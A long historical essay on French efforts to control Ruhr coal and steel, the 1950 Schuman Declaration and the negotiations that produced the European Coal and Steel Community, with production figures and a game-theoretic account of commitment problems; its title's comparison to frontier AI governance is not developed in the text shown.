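# The European Coal and Steel Community and Euratom: pooling war industries among rivals, and whether the model fits frontier AI

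## The Ruhr problem: controlling German coal and steel before 1950

The European Coal and Steel Community was an international organisation that governed the coal and steel industries of its member states from 1952 to 2002. Its founders were Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany, known to historians as the Six. In 1958 the same states set up the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which still exists. Both grew out of a proposal by Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, who offered on 9 May 1950 to put French and West German coal and steel under one authority so that war between the two countries would become materially impossible. Since 2023 several writers have suggested something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

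Pooling an industry here means placing the firms of several states under common rules and a common authority. It does not require common ownership, and the mines and steelworks of the Six kept their owners. A supranational authority is a body whose decisions bind states and firms without each government's consent. Governments can pool an industry without creating such a body if each keeps a veto. A group of states can also set up an authority that binds only one country, which is roughly what the victors of the Second World War did to West Germany in 1949. By then France had spent some thirty years looking for a way to live next to the Ruhr, the coal and steel district in the west of Germany.

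### Why coal and steel counted as war industries

Guns, shells, armour plate, warships, lorries and railways all took steel, and making steel began with coke, which is coal that has been heated to drive off its gases. Guy Greer, who had worked on coal for the commission that collected German reparations after the First World War, described the process in the Institute of Economics' *The Ruhr-Lorraine Industrial Problem* (1925). In a blast furnace, coke supplies the heat, and its carbon removes the oxygen from the iron ore, leaving molten iron. Steelmakers then burn off most of the carbon left in the iron. The coke has to be hard because the bottom layer supports a charge 80 to 100 feet high, and soft coke crumbles and blocks the draught.

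The gases from coke ovens also had military uses. Chemical firms made explosives from the tar and ammonia, and benzol served as motor fuel. Coal also powered the trains and most of the power stations, so a country with good coking coal could get much of what it needed for a long war from one district. But the same furnaces also made steel for rails and bridges, and the same ammonia went into fertiliser. Nearly all the problems with the controls described below arose because any limit on Germany's capacity to arm also limited goods that the rest of Europe wanted.

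France had iron ore in Lorraine, less than 150 miles from the Ruhr, but was short of coke. Greer put the 1913 output of the French coking industry at about 2.9 million tonnes, plus roughly a million that the steel firms made for themselves. Lorraine ore took 1.1 to 1.3 tonnes of coke for each tonne of pig iron, and France made 5.2 million tonnes of pig iron that year, so its furnaces must have been roughly two to three million tonnes short. France's own coking coal was of poorer quality, and because the country burned far more coal than it mined, it could not spare much for the coke ovens. Germany made 34.6 million tonnes of coke and exported over nine million, most of it to furnaces in France, Belgium and Luxembourg.

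By 1950 French steelmakers still needed Ruhr coke, but German steelmakers had learned to do without Lorraine ore. Even in 1913, when it still held part of Lorraine, Germany imported about 14 million tonnes of ore, mostly from Sweden, Spain and France. *La Ruhr a remplacé les États-Unis comme principal fournisseur de la France* (1950), in Le Monde, reported that France sent Germany almost no ore.

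The Ruhr alone mined 114.2 million tonnes of coal in 1913, according to *Coal and coke output by basin within the Community* (1963), from CVCE, an archive of European integration at the University of Luxembourg. The whole of France mined about 41 million. For later years, the best series is CVCE's *The production of coal and steel in Europe (1936-1958)* (1959), which the Communities' own statisticians compiled. It covers western Germany as a whole, but the Ruhr mined more than nine tenths of that coal in 1952, so the coal figures are close to the Ruhr's own.

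| Million tonnes | German coal | French coal | German steel | French steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 114.2 (Ruhr only) | 40.8 | 18.9 (whole empire, with Luxembourg) | 4.7 |
| 1938 | 137.0 | 46.5 | 17.9 | 6.2 |
| 1949 | 103.2 | 51.2 | about 9 | about 9 |

The German figures for 1938 and 1949 exclude the Saar, a smaller coal and steel district on the French border. In the last row, France is level with Germany in steel for the first time in the table. This was four years after a war that had wrecked German industry, and Allied limits were still in force.

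### Occupation, cartel and ceilings

France first tried to control the Ruhr by force. In January 1923, after the Reparation Commission had found Germany in default on its coal deliveries, French and Belgian troops occupied the region. The German government told miners and railwaymen to stop work and paid them with newly printed money, which destroyed an already collapsing currency. According to figures Greer reprinted, some of them estimates, German pig iron output fell from 8.0 million tons in 1922 to 4.4 million in 1923, while French output rose only from 5.1 to 5.3 million. The occupation therefore hurt Germany badly but did little for French iron production. By the autumn Berlin had given up the resistance, and mine owners were signing delivery contracts with the occupiers. But the franc was weakening, and Britain and the United States wanted the troops out. The last of them left in August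 1925, after the Dawes Plan of 1924 had rescheduled reparations.

The episode still shaped British policy in 1946. When France asked for control of the Ruhr again, Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, wrote that June that the experiment of 1923 had set back Europe's recovery and helped to prepare the way for the Nazis. The claim about the Nazis is too strong, since they won only 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928, before the slump, but it was widely believed in London and counted against France.

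Steelmakers next tried to reach an agreement without their governments. In September 1926 the producers of Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar formed the International Steel Cartel, which gave each national group a share of total output. A group that exceeded its share paid a fine of four dollars a tonne into a common fund. German firms had the largest quota and the most spare capacity. They exceeded their quota and complained about the fines they paid, and the quota system broke down in the depression. A new version of the cartel, formed in 1933, divided up export markets and lasted until the war. Neither version restricted how buyers used the steel, and Germany rearmed while its steelmakers were members.

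Critics of the 1950 proposal saw it as the cartel under a new name. Jean Monnet, who ran the French planning commission and whose staff drafted the proposal, had a memorandum written to rebut that charge, and the American secretary of state forwarded a translation to Washington in Acheson (1950), *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*. According to the memorandum, firms in a cartel agree in private to fix prices and divide markets to protect their profits, while independent officials would run the pool in public view and aim to raise output. This was a promise about a body that did not yet exist, but it fairly describes the difference between pooling and a cartel.

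After 1945 the victors could give Germany orders. The most drastic proposal had come from Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, who in September 1944 called for stripping the Ruhr of its industry and putting the area under international control. Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a version at Quebec that month. Roosevelt backed away within weeks, after the plan reached the newspapers and his secretaries of state and war objected.

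The Allies kept limits on German steel output. In March 1946 the four occupying powers limited all of Germany to 5.8 million tonnes of steel a year, about a third of what western Germany alone had made in 1938. Britain and the United States raised the limit to 10.7 million tonnes for their own zones in August 1947. In April 1949 Schuman, Bevin and Acheson (1949) approved an agreement on restricted industries that allowed the new West German state 11.1 million tonnes. For most of this time the limits hardly mattered, because German mills had too little coal to reach them. Western Germany mined 71.1 million tonnes of coal in 1947, about half its 1938 output.

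The ceilings rose because keeping Germany poor was expensive. American and British taxpayers were buying food for zones that could not export enough to pay for their own, and the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that began in 1948, depended on Ruhr coal and steel to rebuild western Europe. The quarrel with the Soviet Union was another reason to raise them.

France wanted something more permanent than a ceiling. In February 1945 Charles de Gaulle, then head of the provisional government, called for the Ruhr to lie outside any future German state, and in September his foreign minister, Georges Bidault, asked the other powers to separate the Rhineland and Westphalia from Germany. The Soviet Union preferred to have all four powers control the Ruhr together. Britain, which occupied the district, wanted neither outcome, and in 1946 it placed the Ruhr inside a new German state, North Rhine-Westphalia.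 France then lowered its demand. From February 1947, according to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, it asked for international ownership of the mines and steelworks and an international body to manage them and distribute their output. That November the British and Americans instead put a German administration in charge of the mines. A year later they issued a law on breaking up the big combines, again over French protests.

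France detached only the Saar, which it brought into a customs and currency union. France had owned the Saar mines after the First World War, until the inhabitants voted by nine to one in 1935 to return to Germany. The Saar could not replace the Ruhr. It mined 14.3 million tonnes of coal in 1949, but its coal made weak coke. Greer had reported that furnaces could use Saar coal only with about a fifth of Ruhr coal mixed in, and that Saar coking coal was worth only 62 per cent as much to them as the same weight from the Ruhr.

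### The International Authority for the Ruhr

France finally got a share in an allocation board. The United States agreed to the board in March 1948, on condition that it served the Marshall Plan. The *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr (London, 28 April 1949)* set it up between Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, with a seat for Germany. It began work in Düsseldorf that September.

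The Authority's main power was to divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German consumption and export. It fixed minimum amounts for export and left the rest to German users. This gave it strong leverage over coke, since every tonne sent to Lorraine left one less for German blast furnaces. The Authority could also order an end to freight rates, prices or quotas that discriminated against foreign buyers, and its staff could demand reports, question witnesses and inspect records and plants. It could not change the ceiling on German steel production, which was set by agreements among the occupying powers. A separate Military Security Board handled disarmament itself.

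France, Britain, the United States and Germany had three votes each and the three small countries one each, for a total of fifteen. Most decisions needed eight. Until a German government took on the obligations of the agreement, the occupying authorities cast Germany's votes, in practice through a British officer. The British, American and German votes together made nine, enough for a majority, while France and all three small countries had six. This helps explain why CVCE's history describes the French as dissatisfied with a body that was largely their idea.

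Germans objected to more than the vote count, because the Authority controlled only their country's industry. A German government would have to carry out the Authority's decisions, and the other members alone would judge, by majority vote, whether it was in default. They could also amend or end the agreement without Germany. By the definition given earlier, the Authority was supranational towards Germany, which it could bind against its will, but an ordinary committee of government delegates for the other members. Many Germans saw it as a continuation of the occupation, and as a way for France to take Ruhr coal while Allied teams were still dismantling the Ruhr's steelworks.

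Unlike most of the critics, Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first chancellor in September 1949, asked for the same control over the French, Belgian and Luxembourg basins, and made this a condition of recognising the Authority. He did not get it, but in the Petersberg Agreement of November 1949 he promised that West Germany would apply to join. The clause set no special conditions for German entry (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1951), and in the same agreement the Allies cut back the dismantling of factories. In the parliamentary debate that followed, Kurt Schumacher, the leader of the Social Democrats, called Adenauer the chancellor of the Allies.

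In practice the Authority was milder than either side had expected. It set quarterly amounts of coal for export and never used its power over steel. Its first four allocations were unanimous, but coal was becoming plentiful then and there was little to dispute. When the Korean War made coal scarce again, the other members outvoted the Germans on exports in each of the first three quarters of 1951. By then the Six had signed the coal and steel treaty, and the Allies moved the allocations out of the Authority, partly because they feared that open quarrels would hurt the treaty's chances in the parliaments. The Authority closed once the new Community replaced it.

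### France's position in the spring of 1950

The monthly steel figures, which Le Monde printed two days after Schuman's announcement, had begun to look bad for France. In November 1949 West Germany made 765,000 tonnes and France 723,000. In February 1950 West Germany made 899,000 and France 722,000, and in March 1,015,000 and 475,000, though strikes explain much of the French fall that month. West Germany's March output amounts to some 12 million tonnes a year, already above the ceiling on German output.

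France was meanwhile relying more on the Ruhr for coal, importing about 657,000 tonnes a month in 1949, up from 388,000 in 1948. Imports of American coal, which had been 747,000 tonnes a month in 1948, had stopped by February 1950. Since September 1949 the French and German governments had also been arguing over German coal prices, because the mines charged foreign customers more than German ones. French steelmakers therefore paid more for Ruhr coal than their German competitors, whose steel was cheaper. Le Monde thought the growing glut of coal would settle the dispute, but Monnet did not expect the larger Ruhr problem to resolve itself.

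*Discussion paper by Jean Monnet (3 May 1950)* set out the position for the French government. Germany was asking to raise its steel production from 11 to 14 million tonnes. Monnet predicted that France would refuse and the Americans would insist. "Eventually we will express some reservations," he wrote, "but we will give in." He expected this to lead to cheap German exports, calls for protection from French industry and the return of the pre-war cartels. He also thought Germany might look to the East for markets and then for political agreements.

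Monnet was arguing for his own plan in the paper and made the alternative look as bleak as he could, but he was soon proved right about the ceiling on German steel. In September 1950, with the Korean War under way, the three Western powers agreed to let West Germany exceed the ceiling where the extra output served Western defence. France already had little left to bargain with that spring. It could not hold the ceiling without American support or use the Ruhr Authority without British or American votes. German consent to the Authority was grudging and would not last. Monnet expected the decisions to be made under American pressure in London, where the British, French and American foreign ministers were to meet on 11 May.

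## Schuman's proposal of May 1950 and its argument for peace

Monnet wanted the French government to make an offer before the London meeting, while it could still bargain with its controls over Germany. The idea was older. Etienne Hirsch, an engineer who worked for Monnet during and after the war, remembered finding him in Algiers in the summer of 1943 with a map of Europe covered in pencil lines. Monnet pointed to the Ruhr and Lorraine and said the danger came from there, because France and Germany forged their weapons from the region's coal and steel. He thought someone had to take the region out of both countries' hands. Hirsch thought it utopian to expect sovereign states to give up such rich territory.

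Hirsch published this recollection only in 1988. *Un changement d'espérance* (Rieben, Nathusius and colleagues, 2000) prints it beside a note Monnet wrote at the time, on 5 August 1943. In the note, Monnet argued that Europe would have no peace if its states rebuilt themselves as separate sovereign powers. He also warned against a treaty that let some countries have armies and forbade others to, because the victors had tried that in 1919.

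### Drafting in secret

On 27 February 1950 Monnet wrote to André Philip, a French socialist politician, that he agreed on the need for an international authority whose decisions countries would have to carry out, but was perplexed about how to get there. In March he began reading notes aloud to Bernard Clappier, who ran Schuman's private office, without letting him keep the text. He then spent two weeks walking in the Alps.

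On 12 April Paul Reuter, a law professor who also advised the French foreign ministry, visited Monnet's office. According to Reuter, Monnet first raised the idea of a Franco-German parliament. He then suggested reviving something like Lotharingia, the medieval kingdom between France and Germany, for the Dutch, Belgians, Luxembourgers, Lorrainers, Saarlanders, Alsatians and Swiss. Reuter objected that people on the frontier had suffered too much to accept weaker ties to their own country. He proposed an economic plan for the border regions instead, which meant coal and iron because those regions depended on heavy industry. By the evening of Sunday 16 April the group had agreed to include the whole coal and steel industry of both countries.

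CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration* lists nine drafts between 17 April and 6 May. Reuter wrote the first overnight, and Pierre Uri, an economist on Monnet's staff, reworked the economic parts. The phrase "materially impossible" first appears in the typed text of the fifth draft, dated 27 April. The seventh, dated 28 April, still included a passage committing France to peaceful German reunification, but the Declaration does not. In the early drafts the authority would fix production quotas, which the drafters later replaced with a temporary production and investment plan. The word "supranational", which Monnet disliked, was added and later removed. Monnet let no technical expert into the secret, so the few people who wrote the Declaration's best-known claim, that war between France and Germany would become "materially impossible", had no military or industrial specialist to check it.

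### The cabinet, Adenauer and Acheson

Clappier gave Schuman a draft to read over the last weekend of April. Schuman, who grew up in Luxembourg and had been a German citizen until 1919, came back on Monday ready to take responsibility for it. Monnet sent him two versions of a covering memorandum, on 1 and 3 May, and spoke to a few ministers one at a time. Acheson relayed to Washington a report from the American embassy in Paris that the French had consulted very few officials below ministerial rank and had not consulted the steel industry. On the evening of 8 May the drafters burned their preparatory papers, though the nine drafts survived.

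Schuman had meanwhile written to Adenauer in a letter dated 7 May, and Adenauer answered with an official letter and a personal one, both dated 8 May. The French cabinet approved the proposal on the morning of 9 May after a very short discussion. Schuman announced it at the foreign ministry at six that evening, and Adenauer held his own press conference in Bonn at eight.

Acheson had stopped in Paris on his way to London. By Acheson's own later account, Schuman told him about the proposal in confidence on Sunday 7 May, and Acheson's first fear was that the French were planning a giant cartel. CVCE's *Dean Acheson during his visit to Paris (9 May 1950)* (1950) is a press photograph of Schuman briefing him about the press conference. The British government heard nothing in advance.

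The *Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman* (1950) shows that Bevin complained about the lack of consultation when the three ministers met on 11 May. All three governments were administering Germany, he said, and he thought they had agreed to consult one another. Acheson answered that this was not always possible, and cited Britain's devaluation of the pound. He also told Bevin that he had not been a party to the French announcement. He had no part in drafting it, but he did not mention what Schuman had told him in Paris. Schuman said the French had kept the plan secret because of the danger of leaks. He told Bevin that talks on the Ruhr and on the law breaking up the German combines had reached deadlock, and that the French had wanted to produce a "psychological shock". He insisted that it was only a proposal and that France had negotiated with nobody.

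### What France proposed

The French government proposed to place all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries. Governments would appoint its independent members, with equal representation for each side, and agree on a chairman. Its decisions would bind the member countries. Coal and steel would cross borders without customs duties or discriminatory freight rates, and buyers in every member country would get them on identical terms. To ease the change, the High Authority would temporarily run a production and investment plan, a system for evening out prices and a fund for restructuring firms. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* contains the full English text.

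The proposal did not change the ownership of firms, and it did not itself end the Ruhr Authority or the other obligations imposed on Germany. An arbitrator would settle any deadlock over the details, and the Americans understood that governments could not appeal against his rulings once the parliaments had ratified the treaty.

In his memorandum to Schuman of 3 May, Monnet was worried mainly about a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He had written in his notes from the Alps that Germany would not cause the next war but would be what the two sides fought over. Monnet thought that both sides were becoming so fixed on the Cold War that their leaders had stopped looking for solutions, and that a dramatic act on one "limited but decisive point" would change how people thought. His argument was about morale, and coal and steel mattered to it because France could act on them quickly,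 whereas the arguments people now usually associate with the plan are about the industries themselves.

There are five of these. The table sets out how far each appears in the two French texts.

| How pooling would prevent war | Declaration, 9 May 1950 | Monnet's memorandum, 3 May 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state can arm without the other's industry | Only the result, war being "materially impossible", with no account of how | Absent |
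| Each sees the other's output and investment | A common investment plan and public reports, but no mention of early warning | Absent |
| Equal access removes a motive for conquest | Supply on identical terms, justified by growth and economic union | The same starting point for French as for German industry, justified by competition |
| A recovering Germany is bound before it is strong | Absent | The main practical worry, mostly about markets, with one sentence on German arms |
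| Shared interests spread to other sectors | Stated outright | Stated outright |

Later readers therefore supplied much of the reasoning, especially in the first two rows. That reasoning may still be right, since Monnet and Schuman were writing to persuade and had no reason to spell out every step.

### Dependence, information and access

To prevent either state from arming alone, the two industries would have to specialise until each lacked some stage of production that the other had. Monnet's staff expected some specialisation. They told the Americans that Lorraine would tend to become the leading producer of heavy steel, and Hirsch thought France might have to close as much as a fifth of its coal capacity. But this specialisation would have made France more dependent on Ruhr coal while giving Germany little reason to depend on France, because the same officials accepted that German steelmakers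 could go on expanding. They also wanted to say as little as possible in public about closures, which the mining districts would have fought.

The drafters did not intend the pool to stop its members from arming. When the Americans asked how it fitted with Western defence, a senior member of Monnet's group answered that if France had to produce more arms, the pool would help to make them efficiently in a common effort. He said he personally thought the plan would end French fear of German aggression, and with it any reason to oppose German rearmament. Acheson received these remarks three days after the Declaration, when France still officially opposed a German army. A pool that helps two countries to arm against a third can still keep them from fighting each other, but only if neither can run its half of the pool without the other.

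The argument that the pool would promote peace by sharing information is more modest. Under the Declaration, a representative of the United Nations would report publicly twice a year on the High Authority's work. The English text refers to safeguarding the Authority's "objectives", where the French drafts refer to its peaceful ends, so the drafters did intend some kind of monitoring. The Ruhr Authority could already inspect German firms, and under the pool France would have to disclose its records as well.

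But France already had information about German steel before the war. Newspapers printed both countries' output every month, and rearmament was widely known by the mid-1930s. Steel tonnage also doesn't show how buyers use the steel. Investment plans are more useful, because a steelworks takes years to build and a government can ask in advance what the extra capacity is for. Even then, someone has to act on the warning for it to prevent a war.

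Contemporaries picked up the argument about equal access fastest. *International Pooling*, a report in a New Zealand newspaper two days after the announcement, said that one authority over the two main sources of coal and steel would remove "one of the basic causes of conflicts". The argument fits the French side of the Ruhr problem well. If French steelmakers could buy coke at the German price, France would gain little by occupying the mines again or by holding down German production to free coal for export.

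The argument is weaker for a state that is already planning a war against someone else. Such a state expects a blockade, and a treaty right to buy coal or ore is useless once the supplier is an enemy, so it wants the mines within its own borders. Equal terms also matter most when coal is scarce, which is when governments are under the most pressure to keep their own coal at home. By 1950 German steelmakers no longer needed Lorraine ore, so equal access to French supplies removed no German motive that still mattered.

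### Binding Germany before it recovered

A recovering Germany is the strongest of the five worries in Monnet's memorandum, but this worry is hard to find in the Declaration, which was an offer to Germany and stressed equality. Monnet predicted that France would give way on the steel ceiling. He also warned that delay might let the time for organising Europe pass, and that France would not be able to prevent Germany from arming. The published English translation has "reaching a settlement" here, but the French original, which Rieben and colleagues reproduce, has *armement*.

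Political scientists would now call this a commitment problem, a term James Fearon made standard in the 1990s. It arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to use the power it will have later. A rival that is stronger now may then prefer to fight at once, even if both sides would do better under a deal that the weaker one cannot guarantee.

In an example with invented numbers, states A and B are dividing something worth 1 to each. A expects to win a war today with probability 0.6 and would suffer losses of 0.1 from fighting, so war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A. If B would suffer the same losses, war is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting, and they could settle on one if nothing were going to change.

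Now suppose that B is recovering from an earlier defeat, and that in a few years A's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.4. War will then be worth 0.3 to A and 0.5 to B, so B will refuse any share below 0.5. If they split the difference, A will get 0.4. Assuming that a war would settle the division for good, A expects 0.5 from attacking now, so it attacks. B could promise today to let A keep 0.55 permanently, and both would prefer that to war, but B will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong.

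The example ignores concessions B could make while it is still weak. Suppose the years before B's recovery make up a sixth of everything A cares about, and B concedes everything in those years. A then gets 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is exactly what it expects from attacking. If B recovers faster than that, no concession it makes before recovering can match what A expects from attacking.

A pool removes A's motive to attack if it keeps A's share above 0.5 after B has recovered. But if A has 0.55 and the total is still 1, B has only 0.45 when it could expect 0.5 from a war, so B now has a motive to attack. To last, the pool has to change something else. It could make B worse off for leaving, for example through the loss of markets or allies, or it could increase the total. If joint production makes the whole worth 1.2, A can have 0.55 and B 0.65, which is more than B could get outside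 the pool by fighting or bargaining. On this view, the Declaration's promises of larger markets and expanding production were part of the security argument. Without some such gain, or some penalty for leaving, a strong Germany could break its commitment to the pool as it could any other promise.

France in 1950 was not really in A's position. Allied troops, including its own, were occupying West Germany, and the Americans would not have let France start a war there. France could try to keep the steel ceiling and the Ruhr Authority for as long as possible, but Monnet expected that to fail. He told Schuman that France could either lose the controls for nothing or, while Germany still wanted to be rid of them, trade them for a permanent say in an authority that also bound France. The memorandum contains no calculation about a preventive war. Later readers added that part, and it describes 1923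 better than 1950. The rest of the logic still applies, because a falling share and an unreliable promise are problems for a state that is bargaining as well as for one considering an attack.

### From coal and steel to other sectors

Schuman and Monnet said openly that a limited first step would lead to others. In the Declaration, the French government said Europe would be built through "concrete achievements which first create a de facto solidarity", and described the pool as a leaven from which a deeper community might grow. The first draft ended more bluntly, with a sentence that the drafters removed the same day. It was about opening a breach in the wall of national sovereignty, small enough to win consent and deep enough to pull the states towards the unity that peace required.

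Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, developed this into a theory in the late 1950s and called it spillover. The theory is that an industry cannot be separated cleanly from the rest of an economy. If French and German steelworks sell in one market while wages, taxes, social charges and freight rates still differ, some firms will lose business for reasons unrelated to how well they make steel. They will press their governments to bring the other policies into line. In May 1950, Monnet's group described the pool to the Americans as a "threshold" that would quickly force further steps, particularly on trade restrictions and domestic policy, but admitted that they had not thought through what would come next.

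The weak point in the spillover argument is that a firm hurt by a half-finished market can ask for a subsidy, an exemption or the old tariff back, and those may be easier for a government to grant than a common tax system. Spillover happens only if governments find it harder to go back than to go on, which depends on politics outside the steel industry. Integrating more sectors also doesn't prevent war by itself. It makes a break more damaging, so the claim about peace still rests on the other four arguments, or on the hope that people who work together long enough will stop thinking of one another as enemies. Monnet held that hope strongly, but it is a claim about attitudes that nobody could have tested in 1950.

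### What "materially impossible" would require

Taken literally, the phrase sets a very high standard. Each country would have to lack some necessary stage in making arms, with no large stocks or other supplier to turn to, and the war would have to last long enough for the shortage to matter. The German campaign against France in 1940 took about six weeks, and the armies fought it mostly with weapons they already had.

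France and West Germany did not meet these conditions in 1950. West Germany had its own coal and steelworks and got its ore mainly from Sweden, which was not going to join the pool. France was in a weaker position because it needed Ruhr coke, but it mined most of the coal it used and had recently bought large amounts from the United States. Losing Ruhr coke would have badly hurt French steelmaking, but France could still have fought.

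Under the Declaration, every mine and mill would stay on the territory of the state that already had it. A government that wanted control of the plants on its own soil could send in officials, order the managers to take instructions from a ministry and stop deliveries abroad, which is much easier than taking a neighbour's industry. The Ruhr miners who stopped work under the occupation of 1923 would probably have obeyed the same orders if they had come from a German government.

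Democracies can do this too. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry by executive order to head off a strike during the Korean War. Company managers kept running the mills for the government. The plants went back to the companies in June because the Supreme Court had ruled against Truman and he accepted the ruling.

The Declaration is more convincing if read as a claim that pooling would make war harder to prepare for and harder to hide. A member government preparing for war would have to defy the High Authority and break a treaty in public. It would also lose customers and suppliers when it most needed them, and its neighbours would probably have some months to respond. This would be a real obstacle for a cautious government but much less of one for a government that had already decided to fight. The French proposed that the High Authority's decisions should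 be enforceable in every member country, but they gave it no police or troops. In a crisis, the courts and police of the state refusing to comply would have had to enforce those decisions.

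## How the six governments reached agreement, 1950 to 1952

France would negotiate only with governments that first accepted the principle of a High Authority whose decisions would bind them. Each government had to declare publicly that pooling coal and steel under such an authority was its immediate aim, though the details could be settled later. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany did so, some with reservations, but Britain refused.

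### Why Britain stayed out

The British government wanted to join the talks without promising to accept the principle, and asked for a paragraph saying so in the joint communiqué. France refused. On 1 June 1950 it sent its own wording to London and asked for an answer by eight o'clock the next evening.

Herbert Morrison chaired the Cabinet meeting on 2 June because Clement Attlee, the prime minister, was abroad and Bevin was in hospital. According to the UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet* (1950), ministers agreed that no British government could accept the principle before it knew how the scheme might affect key industries, exports and employment. They also mentioned the Commonwealth, and thought that joining with private doubts and pulling out later would hurt relations with France more than staying out. Some suspected that France wanted to get out of new commitments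 to defend western Europe. Someone suggested objecting that West Germany could not negotiate without the occupying powers' permission, but Attlee had already welcomed the Franco-German talks in the House of Commons.

The Labour government had taken over the coal mines in 1947 and was about to take over most of the steel industry. Joining the plan would have meant handing an outside board powers the government had only just acquired. Morrison is supposed to have said that the Durham miners "won't wear it". Britain's last offer was a meeting of ministers to discuss how to examine the plan. According to a press report of 4 June in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, France declined and promised to keep London informed from day to day.

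Britain would have been the largest member, since it mined about as much coal as the Six together and made more steel than any one of them. Its ministers would almost certainly have wanted the last word over the High Authority. A Conservative government would probably have wanted the same, since in August 1950 Harold Macmillan proposed at the Council of Europe that a committee of ministers should be able to overrule the Authority. The Dutch and Belgians also had doubts about its powers, and with British backing they might well have turned it into another committee of governments. Monnet's condition kept that argument out of the conference, but it also left France without the partner it had counted on to counterbalance West Germany.

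### The small countries and the price of coal

Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg officials met in Brussels on 7 June to prepare a common position. CVCE's *Summary record of the meeting between Dutch, Belgian and Luxembourg officials* (2003) shows how much their views differed from Monnet's. The Dutch could not accept an authority that took final decisions without scrutiny by, for example, an international parliament. Baron Snoy, who presented a Belgian draft treaty, wanted a country to be able to refuse any decision it judged harmful to its vital interests, answering only to its own public. All three delegations rejected the French idea of an arbitrator who could settle disputes before there was a treaty.

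The conference opened in Paris on 20 June, with Monnet in the chair. Armand Bérard, France's deputy high commissioner in Germany, wrote in his diary that Monnet hoped to have a treaty by the end of the month, but it took nine months. According to Pierre Uri, Monnet had an unusually free hand. Uri remembered getting no instructions from the government except on cartels, though he then qualified the claim. *Time* described the Dutch as the principal objectors in those first weeks. The Dutch and their neighbours accepted an independent High Authority and, according to Europeana's *Multilateral negotiations*, asked in return for a Council of Ministers beside it. The High Authority would need the Council's assent for its strongest measures.

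Belgium was also worried about its mines. At the June meeting, one of its officials said that a tonne of coal for coke ovens cost 640 francs in Belgium, 500 in France, 390 in the Netherlands and 363 in Germany. If the borders simply opened, Belgian steelworks could buy from the Ruhr at little more than half the Belgian price, plus freight, and many Belgian pits would close. The Belgians asked for subsidies and for compensation to firms that the common market put out of business. The other delegations rejected the compensation and agreed in principle to payments for the mines, but did not settle who would pay.

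Under the final terms, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium shared the cost. German and Dutch mines paid a levy of at most 1.5 per cent of their receipts, falling each year over a five-year transition, and the Belgian government had to contribute at least as much as the levy raised. Italy, whose small, expensive steel industry depended on imported coal and scrap, kept its tariffs on steel and coke during the transition and obtained access to iron ore from French North Africa.

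### Korea strengthens the German hand

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, five days after the conference opened. The United States then wanted more German steel and, by September, German troops, so the German delegation could ask for more in Paris.

Bruce (1950), in *Telegram from David Bruce to Dean Acheson on the negotiations*, reported from the American embassy in Paris on 21 September that the Germans had taken a markedly harder line since the summer recess. They wanted a higher tariff around the common market, no rise in German wages and as small a payment as possible to the Belgian mines. If the payments were too high, they said, they might reopen the question of creating the market in one step. Bruce attributed the change to the Korean War, the talk of German rearmament and the higher steel limit Germany was getting outside the coal and steel talks. Monnet had hoped to trade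 France's controls over Germany for a treaty, but the Americans were now giving some of those controls away before Germany had signed anything.

French ministers said much the same to Attlee and Bevin in early December. Spofford (1950), in *The United States Deputy Representative on the North Atlantic Council*, reported second-hand that they had described the Germans as "in trading position" and raising their demands. In October, France had answered the call for German troops with a plan for a European army. It at first proposed to begin talks on the army only after the Six had signed the coal and steel treaty, which made the treaty a step towards the rearmament that Washington wanted.

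The Americans also wanted to drop the limits on German steel. In February 1951 Acheson wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (1951) that the limits should end no later than the day Germany ratified the treaty. He argued that they did nothing for security and hurt the Western allies as much as the Germans, and that the High Authority would control the growth of steel capacity in every member country anyway. He hoped Schuman would promise Adenauer in a letter that the limits would end. He was willing to let the Ruhr Authority go on allocating coal and coke until the High Authority could take over.

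### The Ruhr combines and the coal sales agency

By the end of December an American official thought only two obstacles remained: protection for the Belgian mines and the clauses against cartels. The second was much harder because it involved the ownership of the Ruhr.

The big German steel companies had traditionally owned coal mines. A company with its own mines got its coke at cost and could supply its own furnaces first in a shortage. The mines sold their coal through a joint agency, the Deutscher Kohlen-Verkauf (DKV), so buyers in Lorraine could not get them to compete for their business. The High Authority could forbid charging French and German customers different prices, but that would do little for a French steelmaker if the coal never reached the open market.

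The Allies had been working since 1947 to break up these combines, a policy called deconcentration. In May 1950 the Allied High Commission issued Law 27, which gave them the power to finish the break-up. Robert Bowie, an American specialist in competition law and general counsel to John McCloy, the US high commissioner in Germany, later called himself responsible for the law. In December 1950 the German body that ran the mines was outraged when it concluded from Allied model statutes that the new companies would keep almost no link between coal and steel.

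German producers reasonably defended the sales agency by pointing out that France had put its own mines into one state company, the Dutch had state mines, and Britain had just created the National Coal Board. They also said that joint selling protected jobs and stopped mines from working only their best seams. But the comparison did not address what worried the French, which was that Lorraine's steelworks depended on Ruhr coal. No German steelworks depended on French coal in that way.

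Monnet told the French upper house in July 1951 that the treaty's cartel clauses were France's only means of stopping the Ruhr combines from regrouping, and that without them regrouping was certain once Germany recovered its sovereignty and the occupiers left. The clauses were an unusual solution to the commitment problem. The Allies could break up the combines while they still had the power to do so, and the treaty would then make it illegal for fifty years to reunite them without permission.

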